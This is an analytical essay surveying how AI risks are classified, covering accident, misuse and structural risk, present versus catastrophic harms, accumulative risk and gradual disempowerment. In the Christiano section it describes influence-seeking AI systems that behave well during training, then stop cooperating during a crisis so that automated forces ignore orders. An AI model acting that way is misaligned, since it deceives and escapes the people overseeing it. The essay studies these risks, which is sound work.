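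The name caught on quickly. In December 2022, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* listed "accident, misuse, and structural risks" without comment, citing the 2018 report for misuse and the 2019 essay for structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had offered structure as a perspective, but the paper listed it as a third type of risk.

### Who is to blame

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023), a co-author of ARCHES, wanted people to stop using the two terms altogether. He argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Calling a catastrophe an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that somebody set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger thought the more likely culprits were ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone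 in return for a large personal benefit. A developer may accept a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in return for a fortune, but if everyone else would die too, that risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

Rohin Shah, who had helped diagram the field's hypotheses in 2019, defended the word "accident". He argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger's preferred word, "structural", might excuse developers even more, because it sounds as if no person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric, but replied that "accident" makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

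Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, found the distinction useful with newcomers, who often assumed that any talk of AI killing everyone must be about a person ordering it to. Rob Bensinger, also an alignment researcher, thought "recklessness" would be a worse label than "accident", because researchers who didn't feel reckless would decide it didn't apply to them. A commenter called zeshen compared AI to guns, which kill people in accidents, school shootings and wars. All of these have complicated causes but quite different remedies, and zeshen thought the distinction was still useful for choosing among them.

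Much of this disagreement was about the connotations of one word, but Krueger explained that the real objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed and gave a good counterexample, in which two countries each use an AGI to try to win a war and everyone dies in the crossfire. Each AGI does what its own side wants, and neither side has to be a bad actor.

Krueger also liked a scale of culpability from law, which has five grades. The examples below are invented.

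| Grade | What the developer wanted or knew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Releases a model so that people can build weapons with it |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow | Wants only the sales, but knows that criminals will use the model |
| Recklessness | Knew the harm might follow | Releases the model after tests show it sometimes helps criminals |
| Negligence | Should have known | Skips the tests |
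| Accident | Couldn't have been expected to know | Tests properly and misses a flaw that no known test would reveal |

Anyone who uses only the words "accident" and "misuse" must put each of the middle three grades under one or the other. Amodei and colleagues' paper doesn't settle which. Its abstract defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior", which would include harm the developer foresaw but didn't want. Its longer description would exclude such harm, because it requires the results to be unexpected. The legal scale is more precise, but it still grades one actor at a time. It would help a court judge each general in Byrnes's war, but it wouldn't explain why both sides kept fighting.

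### A kind of risk or a way of looking

A year before Krueger's post, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone tried to settle what "structural risk" meant. Their *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, people can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk and how much changing the incentives would reduce it, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural or how much priority structural risk should get.

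Proportions mislead when a harm depends on more than one cause. Suppose a crash will happen only if a car has a faulty sensor and its makers are under commercial pressure to drive without the brake. Either fixing the sensor or removing the pressure would prevent the crash, so by that measure each cause accounts for 100 per cent of the risk, and the shares add up to 200 per cent. Krueger recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer on structural risk, but the claim that most existential risk is structural is the sort of claim Clarke and Whittlestone had warned about. It makes more sense as a claim that better incentives would prevent most of the risk, which could be true even if better engineering would also prevent most of it.

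Clarke and Whittlestone still found it useful to describe two groups of risks, which correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash and the spread of language models that researchers publish to help their reputations. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include nuclear war after submarines become easy to find. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse.

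Krueger complained in a comment under the post that it still treated the Uber crash too much as an accident, since the engineers had chosen to put looking good before safety. Clarke, who co-wrote the post, largely agreed and added that its categories now seemed to introduce mostly "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Clarke thought people should just remember that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. One could call a risk structural if it is mostly due to incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

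*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) keeps a version of Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups, which it calls "antecedent structural causes" and "antecedent AI system causes", and adds a third, "deleterious feedback loops", in which each effect makes the next one stronger. The paper's examples range from the habit of publishing models openly, which may let unsafe systems spread, to the effects of social media algorithms on politics.

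One of Kilian's examples is a gradual narrowing of human choice. AI systems tend to recommend whatever seems best or most probable, people follow the advice, and their choices become data for later recommendations. Suppose 60 per cent of companies use one supplier and 40 per cent use another, and an AI system always recommends the more popular one. If half of all companies follow the advice each year and the rest divide between the suppliers in the previous year's proportions, the leading supplier's share rises to 80, 90 and then 95 per cent. No company has made a mistake, but the other supplier may go out of business.

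Kilian admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each cause sets off others. It is also so broad that using AI to design a biological weapon counts as an antecedent AI system cause, although this is a clear example of misuse. If nearly every risk counts as structural, the label conveys little information.

Later classifications often no longer assume that each risk belongs in only one category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions. (Chin's first names are Ze Shen, so this is probably the commenter who compared AI to guns.) Accident and misuse are the two values of one dimension, and structure is a value of another. The last column gives Chin's description of the risk that someone uses AI to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

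| Dimension | Values | Weapons risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Succeeds |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent or several | One |
| Linearity | Linear, or non-linear (structural) | Linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to others too | Those involved |
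| Order | Direct effect or knock-on effect | Direct |

The scheme allows 192 combinations, so a risk can be both intentional and structural. Applying it still takes judgement. For example, it is odd to say that a biological weapon harms only the people involved in making or using it. Chin also defines structural risks by complicated causal paths that involve feedback and cascades, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe focused on incentives. An arms race between two states is structural in their sense even if its causes are quite simple.

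The accident category has also been split. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents, in which people or AI systems cause harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. An example of an accident is the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft because of a missing hyphen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

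Some recent work treats structure as a kind of risk and quantifies it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave competitive dynamics and governance failure a 14 to 17 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes if things continue as they are. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, defines competitive dynamics partly by the greater danger that racing developers will release unsafe systems. A catastrophe of that sort would count as both competitive dynamics and a system failure, so adding such percentages together would count it twice. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues instead that risk is not a fixed property of an AI system, and that regulators are therefore mistaken to sort systems into levels of risk in advance.

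### Whether anyone can specialise in it

Universities can hire people to study structural risk and charities can fund programmes on it if it is a distinct kind of risk, whereas a perspective that everyone working on AI risk needs is easy for each of them to leave to the others. Krueger has complained that the safety community made predictable mistakes by ignoring structural causes, such as being too optimistic that companies would put safety before competitiveness. Better training for people who already study accidents and misuse might correct such mistakes without creating a new specialism.

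Structural risk is also too varied a subject for one expert. Someone who knows how submarines hide probably can't say much about monopolies or the effects of social media. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of its 2025 safety plan, saying that each may need "a bespoke approach". People can, however, specialise in one mechanism. Kilian found little research on structural risks in general, except on nuclear and other strategic weapons, where scholars of deterrence already had the skills, and on rapid social change. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) is about a single structural risk, that of using AI to reason under uncertainty, though it warns against studying that risk in isolation.

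*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had hoped historians would provide. It looks for a common pattern in the organisations behind three technological disasters and argues that AI developers are already following it. A company following this pattern can complete every safety evaluation and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because the drift affects the evaluations too. Three disasters can't show how often organisations with this pattern avoid failure, but the argument suggests what an outside inspector might look for.

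The case for specialists is stronger where nobody acts badly or carelessly. In some of Clarke and Whittlestone's example scenarios, much as in Critch's production web, economic or military competition leads competent, well-intentioned people to hand control to AI systems. Researchers who study accidents or misuse might never come across this problem because it involves no faulty system to repair or criminal to stop.

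## Present harms or future catastrophe

While people in AI safety argued about accidents and misuse, other researchers studied how employers, police forces and technology companies were already using AI. Their field, AI ethics, deals mostly with present harms, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. AI safety, in the narrower sense that some of its members prefer, deals with catastrophes that future systems might cause.

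According to Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), people who worked on bias or surveillance long saw themselves as working in separate fields. The two main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both began in 2018. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates how sharp the division became with a 2023 interview of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

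Some of the vocabulary came from the safety side. *Alignment and safety part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, says that researchers adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make concern about existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. People also spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. They counted AI ethics as short-term safety, along with self-driving cars, although the two fields were almost entirely separate. The labels implied that existential risk was far off.

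### Four distinctions in one

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected. For example, the institutions that governments create to deal with today's AI will probably have to deal with its successors too. A year later, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed four distinctions: which systems cause the harm, when it occurs, how certain it is and how large it is.

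These distinctions often coincide, so two labels seemed to be enough. Bias in software involves existing systems, is happening now, is well documented and is rarely catastrophic. A takeover by superintelligent AI differs in all four respects. But many risks resemble bias in some of these respects and a takeover in others.

| Risk | Systems | Timing | Certainty | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Current | Now | High | Limited |
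| Takeover by superintelligent AI | Much more advanced | Later | Low | Extreme |
| AI that helps find nuclear submarines | Current or slightly better | Soon | Low | Extreme |
| Job losses from better office software | More advanced | Later | High | Moderate |
| Slow decline in people's ability to tell what is true | Current | Builds up over decades | Low | Possibly extreme |

If each distinction has only two values, there are 16 possible combinations, and "near-term" and "long-term" describe just two. The last row of the table is especially hard to place. A researcher in AI ethics might find its worst outcome too speculative, while one in AI safety might lose interest because it doesn't require advanced AI.

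If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, some "long-term" risks may come sooner than the full effects of systems already in use.

### Boring apocalypses and unsexy risks

Researchers who studied global catastrophes in general had already questioned the emphasis on sudden disasters. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that the field concentrated too much on hazards, the events that start a catastrophe, and too little on vulnerability and exposure. If a solar storm damages power grids, for example, the storm is the hazard, a shortage of spare transformers is a vulnerability, and exposure depends on how many people need electricity to get clean water. Someone who looks only for storms big enough to end civilisation will overlook the risk that a moderate storm could destroy a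 fragile society.

Liu, Lauta and Maas thought such "boring apocalypses" might be the more common and more difficult problem. They also warned that concentrating on spectacular hazards could leave humanity more vulnerable overall. Their approach allows more remedies, because people can make a society less fragile without knowing which hazard will strike it.

Karin Kuhlemann made a related point in a 2019 paper on "sexy" and "unsexy" catastrophic risks. Sexy risks tend to begin suddenly, involve technology and fit neatly into one area of expertise. Unsexy ones build up gradually, result from how large numbers of people behave, and cross disciplines. They are neglected because people get used to slow changes and no group of experts regards them as its problem. Kuhlemann's main example was overpopulation. Many readers will doubt that it is as dangerous as Kuhlemann believed, but the explanation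 for neglect doesn't depend on it.

Neither paper was mainly about AI, but both appeared several years before most of the debate about slow catastrophes from AI. Anyone in AI safety who followed research on other catastrophic risks could therefore have known of the idea.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he understood a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and not as a combination of events that is bad in total. On this view, an existential catastrophe is the moment in history when humanity fails. Kasirzadeh uses this passage to define the conventional view of existential risk from AI and sets an alternative beside it:

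- The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline.
- The accumulative hypothesis is that it comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system, which gains control of network after network without effective resistance. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each damage a part of society, and damage to one part worsens the damage to others.

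Ord's definition is less restrictive than this contrast suggests, because a decisive event need not be abrupt. A boat may drift towards a waterfall for hours, but at some moment it becomes impossible to turn round. The definition draws attention to that moment and away from the hours of drifting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticised a similar focus on only the last step in a causal chain. Ord did recognise gradual catastrophes elsewhere, and contrasted the slow build-up of climate change with the suddenness of nuclear war.

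Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

1. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person responds. Each success makes the next one easier, and rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
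2. Criminals break into household devices, at first to steal identities. Later they link the devices into networks that can attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Mass surveillance spreads from authoritarian states to democracies. People begin to censor themselves because someone might be watching, and they lose trust in institutions.
4. Automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy splits into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.
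5. Governments and companies use the data they collect for discriminatory profiling, which makes existing inequalities worse and further discourages dissent.

An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. The unstable financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

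Most of the five harms are familiar subjects in AI ethics. Kasirzadeh's contribution is to connect them to one another and to existential risk. The choice of trigger weakens the example, though. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance might bring down a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Judging how much the earlier harms matter would require comparing the same attack with and without them.

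### Whether society would recover

An obvious objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that people usually recover from the kinds of harm it describes, since civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected than the modern world, where trouble in one region or industry quickly reaches the rest. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

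An example with invented numbers shows how much connections between systems can matter. Suppose a shock has a 10 per cent chance of knocking out each of five essential systems, such as electricity and banking. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the other four depend on electricity, and each has a 90 per cent chance of failing when the power does, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6 per cent. If years of smaller attacks have also left the grid with a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all five rises to about 33 per cent.

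But this explains only why a collapse might spread everywhere, not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example of a permanent collapse, because most economies were growing again within a year or two. The argument still needs a reason why people could not repair the damage.

Suppose AI does one unit of new damage to society every year, and people repair a fraction r of the existing damage every year. Damage D stops growing when repairs keep pace with new damage:

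rD = 1, so D = 1/r

Damage levels off at 5 units if people repair 20 per cent of it a year, and at 20 units if they repair only 5 per cent. A society that collapses at 15 units would never collapse in the first case but would collapse in the 28th year in the second, even though AI does the same amount of new damage in both.

The objection therefore succeeds against harms that leave people able to correct problems, but is weaker against harms that reduce this ability, as several in the scenario do. People who can't agree on facts have trouble agreeing on how to fix things, and people who are afraid to criticise a government can't easily correct it. Whether a present harm reduces people's ability to correct problems may be a better test of whether it could contribute to an existential catastrophe than how bad it is today.

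Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. Under the proposal, many separate bodies would watch different parts of society and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The most advanced AI would be subject to central control, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how to determine when damage becomes critical, and without that threshold it would be hard to tell an approaching collapse from ordinary trouble.

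The scenario also ends in a collapse that everyone would notice. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could leave the electricity on and the shops full.

### What the two literatures study

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of published research and the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

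They compared the words in titles and abstracts, then listed the risks each field studied, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. One author assigned each paper up to three risks from its own field's list and, separately, up to three from the combined list.

The ethics papers were almost the only ones to cover racial disparities, facial recognition, management of workers by algorithm, and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. The safety papers were almost the only ones to cover catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models, self-improving agents, collusion between AI systems, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Both fields studied several other problems, but usually approached them differently.

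| Shared concern | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI systems | Explanations that people can use to understand or contest a decision | Understanding, monitoring and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Tests and benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
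| Secrecy about training data | Where the data came from, and whether it is illegal or abusive | How the data affects what a model can do and what it memorises |
| Use in new conditions | Whether a system remains fair | Whether it still works |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They counted scores below 3 as low, which divided the papers into four groups.

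| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | A lot | 72 |
| Critical bridging | A lot | A lot | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | A lot | Little | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48 against 0.34 per cent), while safety papers were nearly twice as likely to build a bridge between the fields (2.14 against 1.19 per cent). These percentages represent very few papers, and the scores are somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was moderate at first and became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

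The 95.4 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they apply the label to any paper that doesn't discuss those tensions. A researcher who has found a faster way to detect unusual inputs has no particular reason to mention them. Most papers in any two neighbouring fields would probably get the same label.

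The topics of the other 163 papers show more clearly what was lost because of the division. About a third of the bridging and confrontation papers dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share with teaching AI systems what people value. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Researchers who crossed between the fields tended to discuss whose values AI should follow and how to govern it, rather than the engineering.

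Only six of the 163 papers addressed the possibility that individually safe AI systems might be unsafe together. Such harm is central to the accumulative hypothesis. To study it, researchers would need to combine knowledge of work and surveillance from one field with knowledge of technical system failures from the other.

### What "AI safety" should mean

In 2025 the division became a dispute about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue against the narrower usage, which they call the Catastrophic Conception.

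Part of their argument is that large and small harms often have the same cause. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training text contained both. Research on existing systems is also easier to carry out and check. Under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could run similar experiments, but only the team that said its results would apply to future systems would be doing AI safety. Teams that already believe in catastrophic risk are the most likely to say this, so the definition excludes others.

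Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the emphasis on extinction could lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to oppose safety measures in general. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh added that practical lawmakers might be wary of anything that sounds like science fiction.

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, give an example of what a broader field might study. They cite a finding that online advertisements for writing and coding work fell by 21 per cent after the release of ChatGPT. Beyond the effect on wages, they think replacing workers could weaken people's control over society, including the influence people have because institutions need them to take part.

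There is also a good case for keeping the term narrow, because the worst possible harms might get less attention if they had to compete with every other problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that catastrophic risks would still come first wherever work on them would prevent the most harm. That principle is fair but of little practical help, since the two fields disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and therefore about how much harm such work would prevent. According to *Alignment and safety part one*, people worried about extinction popularised the more specific term "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety".

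A very broad term may also stop meaning much. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the UK's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency being responsible for preventing discrimination and retraining people who had lost their jobs.

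Fearnley and Habli take neither side, but they make it harder for either to claim the original meaning of "safety". In traditional safety engineering, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, systemic injustice and existential risk from superintelligence are both later additions.

Governments could also narrow the term in ways neither side had proposed. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned", but the minister responsible insisted the institute's work would not change.

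The new priorities included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, so the government had not simply chosen to focus on future catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* pointed out that these harms all have a clear perpetrator. The change moved the institute towards the misuse side of the older contrast between accident and misuse, and away from harms that nobody intends.

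Even under the broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out much of the research on power and legitimacy because it isn't naturally about reducing harm, though they do count the concentration of power in private companies as a safety problem. If people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that make them well, researchers who look for harms, large or small, may find little to report for years.

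## Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without a coordinated seizure of power. The term became standard after January 2025, when six researchers argued that this process could end in a permanent loss of control even if each AI system did roughly what its developer wanted. Christiano had described something similar in 2019, and *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) had asked whether an AI takeover could happen gradually.

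### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described AI failure in two parts, a slow one that ends in a "whimper" and a sudden one that ends in a "bang". He thought real failure would probably not look like the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

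The gradual failure, or "whimper," comes from pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies, so it widens the advantage that measurable goals already have.

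Suppose a government judges its police by the number of reported burglaries. Preventing a burglary takes ten hours, and talking a victim out of reporting one takes two. With 1,000 hours, the police can prevent 100 burglaries or hide 500, so a system that optimises the statistic will hide them. Police forces have long faced this temptation, but AI would be much better at finding ways to lower the statistic without preventing burglaries.

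Christiano expected people to notice such problems for a while and respond with better measures and bans on the worst manipulation. In his scenario, the system eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand the repairs to AI that also pursues something measurable. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers only make them feel influential. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for some time.

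The bang comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well helps a system gain influence, so developers can't easily distinguish a system that seeks influence from one that is only trying to do its job. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to expect them is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But developers modify systems gradually and might instil the right behaviour before any system is clever enough to fake it.

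Influence-seeking systems would be useful and harmless until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The systems would then stop cooperating, and one failure would set off others. In a bloodless version, military leaders would give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

Of Christiano's two scenarios, the whimper and the bang, only the bang requires AI systems that seek power. He nevertheless presented both as results of failing at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He left open whether people could lose control even after succeeding at it.

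### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and states, even without a sudden takeover. Two years earlier, Krueger, one of its six authors, had criticized the division of AI risks into accident and misuse. A version of the paper appeared at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

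Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests, despite harms such as war and pollution. They give two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and thought, so neglecting people too badly would damage the institutions. This second influence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

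If AI does the work better or more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people to do it, and people's deliberate efforts to steer those institutions become weaker. A strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a consumer with no income can't influence what companies make. Institutions also reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Managers and officials who keep people involved lose out to those who don't.

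In the economy, people lose their wages and gradually stop making the decisions. Economists' standard objection is that comparative advantage leaves even the least productive worker something worthwhile to do. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another of the six authors, answered in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that slow, unreliable humans would be too costly to include in fast automated production. If an hour of someone's work is worth £5 to a company, but waiting for and checking it costs £8, the company won't take the work even for free.

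AI produces more and more of culture, including art, argument and even companionship. Human cultures have had to keep enough of their members alive and productive to survive. An ideology that killed everyone who held it would disappear with them. If machines can do the work and spread the ideas, a culture can survive without keeping people alive and productive.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. The example below shows an invented country's budget before and after AI replaces most workers. The country taxes wages and profits at 30 per cent in both cases, and the amounts are in billions a year.

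| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Profits | 200 | 1,500 |
| Tax revenue | 360 | 480 |
| Share of revenue that comes from profits | 17% | 94% |
| Revenue gained if better schools raise wages by 5% | 15 | 1.5 |
| Revenue lost if strikes cut wages by a tenth | 30 | 3 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of profits moves abroad | 6 | 45 |

The government is a third richer than before. If the better schools cost 10 billion a year, they used to pay for themselves and now lose 8.5 billion. Strikers can barely affect the budget, while companies that threaten to leave can seriously damage it. A finance minister who only wants to balance the budget now has good reason to listen to companies and little reason to educate anyone.

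Pressure on the state then affects the economy and culture. Companies can use their new influence to weaken rules that protect human jobs, which further increases their profits and influence. The government can use AI to monitor people and shape their opinions, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. People become less able to protect their economic position through politics and, at the same time, their political position through culture. Kulveit and colleagues regard this interaction as the main reason people might see the problem and still fail to stop it.

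Governments have reasons besides money to look after people, however. Pensioners can't usefully strike, yet rich democracies spend huge sums on them, partly because they vote. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and remains a democracy. A defender of the argument could reply that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that Norwegians still count its votes and staff its police. Nobody knows how a democracy would fare if machines did those jobs too.

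The claim that the loss would be permanent also rests on the idea that states would no longer depend on people. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still needed people, and states that failed to meet their people's basic needs eventually collapsed. A state with automated farms, factories and soldiers might not collapse. Until AI can do all that physical work, though, even a state that has stopped caring about its people has to worry about how they will react.

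Kulveit and colleagues support these steps with history and economic reasoning, not measurements of influence people have already lost. They judged that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, based on the research that existed in early 2025.

### No good place on the axes

The risk has something in common with scenarios on all five axes but doesn't fit well on any of them.

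| Axis | Nearest end | Why the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow takeoff | Slow | People could also lose influence after a fast takeoff, or with no takeoff at all |
| One dominant power or many | Many | Competition drives the process, but every human competitor might lose |
| Tool or agent | Neither | People can become dependent on advice as well as on systems that act |
| Accident or misuse | Neither | Nothing has to malfunction, and nobody needs a bad purpose |
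| Present harm or future catastrophe | Both | It could begin with ordinary office software and become catastrophic decades later |

The takeoff row simplifies Christiano's view. He thought the slow failure he described would get worse as AI progress got faster. In a fast enough takeoff, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

Chin proposed seven dimensions for describing any catastrophic risk, and classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. Competency, entity and order are all marked "variable", so the scheme doesn't specify whether the AI succeeds or fails, who causes the harm, or how directly. Chin's example follows one route, in which AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford to live. Most of the remedies come late on this route, in how society adopts AI and whether it meets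 people's needs, and developers have little control over either.

Kulveit and colleagues used the existing categories to explain why their paper was needed. They wrote that discussion of AI risk focused mostly on deliberate misuse and on misaligned systems that abruptly try to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that these scenarios had motivated most of the work. Authors have a reason to emphasise what others have missed, however. Christiano's essay was well known by then, and he had already said in 2019 that none of its concerns were new.

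### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, wrote the most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He called it very rough, but it raises a question that defenders of the argument have to answer: why wouldn't people who no longer earn wages live on what they own?

Davidson reasons that if AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they are paid, competition between copies may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Competition also doesn't require AI to own anything, since an investor can let an AI trade without supervision and still keep the profits.

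Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is less secure than it sounds. It is hard to own a share of everything that will matter in an economy that technology is transforming. Property rights and redistribution both require a state to enforce them, so people who live on capital or benefits would depend even more on the state, even though it would no longer depend on them. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in how it is spent, having once had a large one.

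Davidson accepts that a few people might end up with nearly all the wealth. But he calls that power concentration, where a few people keep control and everyone else loses it, and he sees no convincing route from there to everyone losing control. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, they can have truthful AI advisers, more intelligent than any human, who would warn them that they were about to lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see why so few people, with so much to lose, wouldn't make a deal.

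He guessed that everyone losing power despite solved alignment was a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He offered no calculation for this figure.

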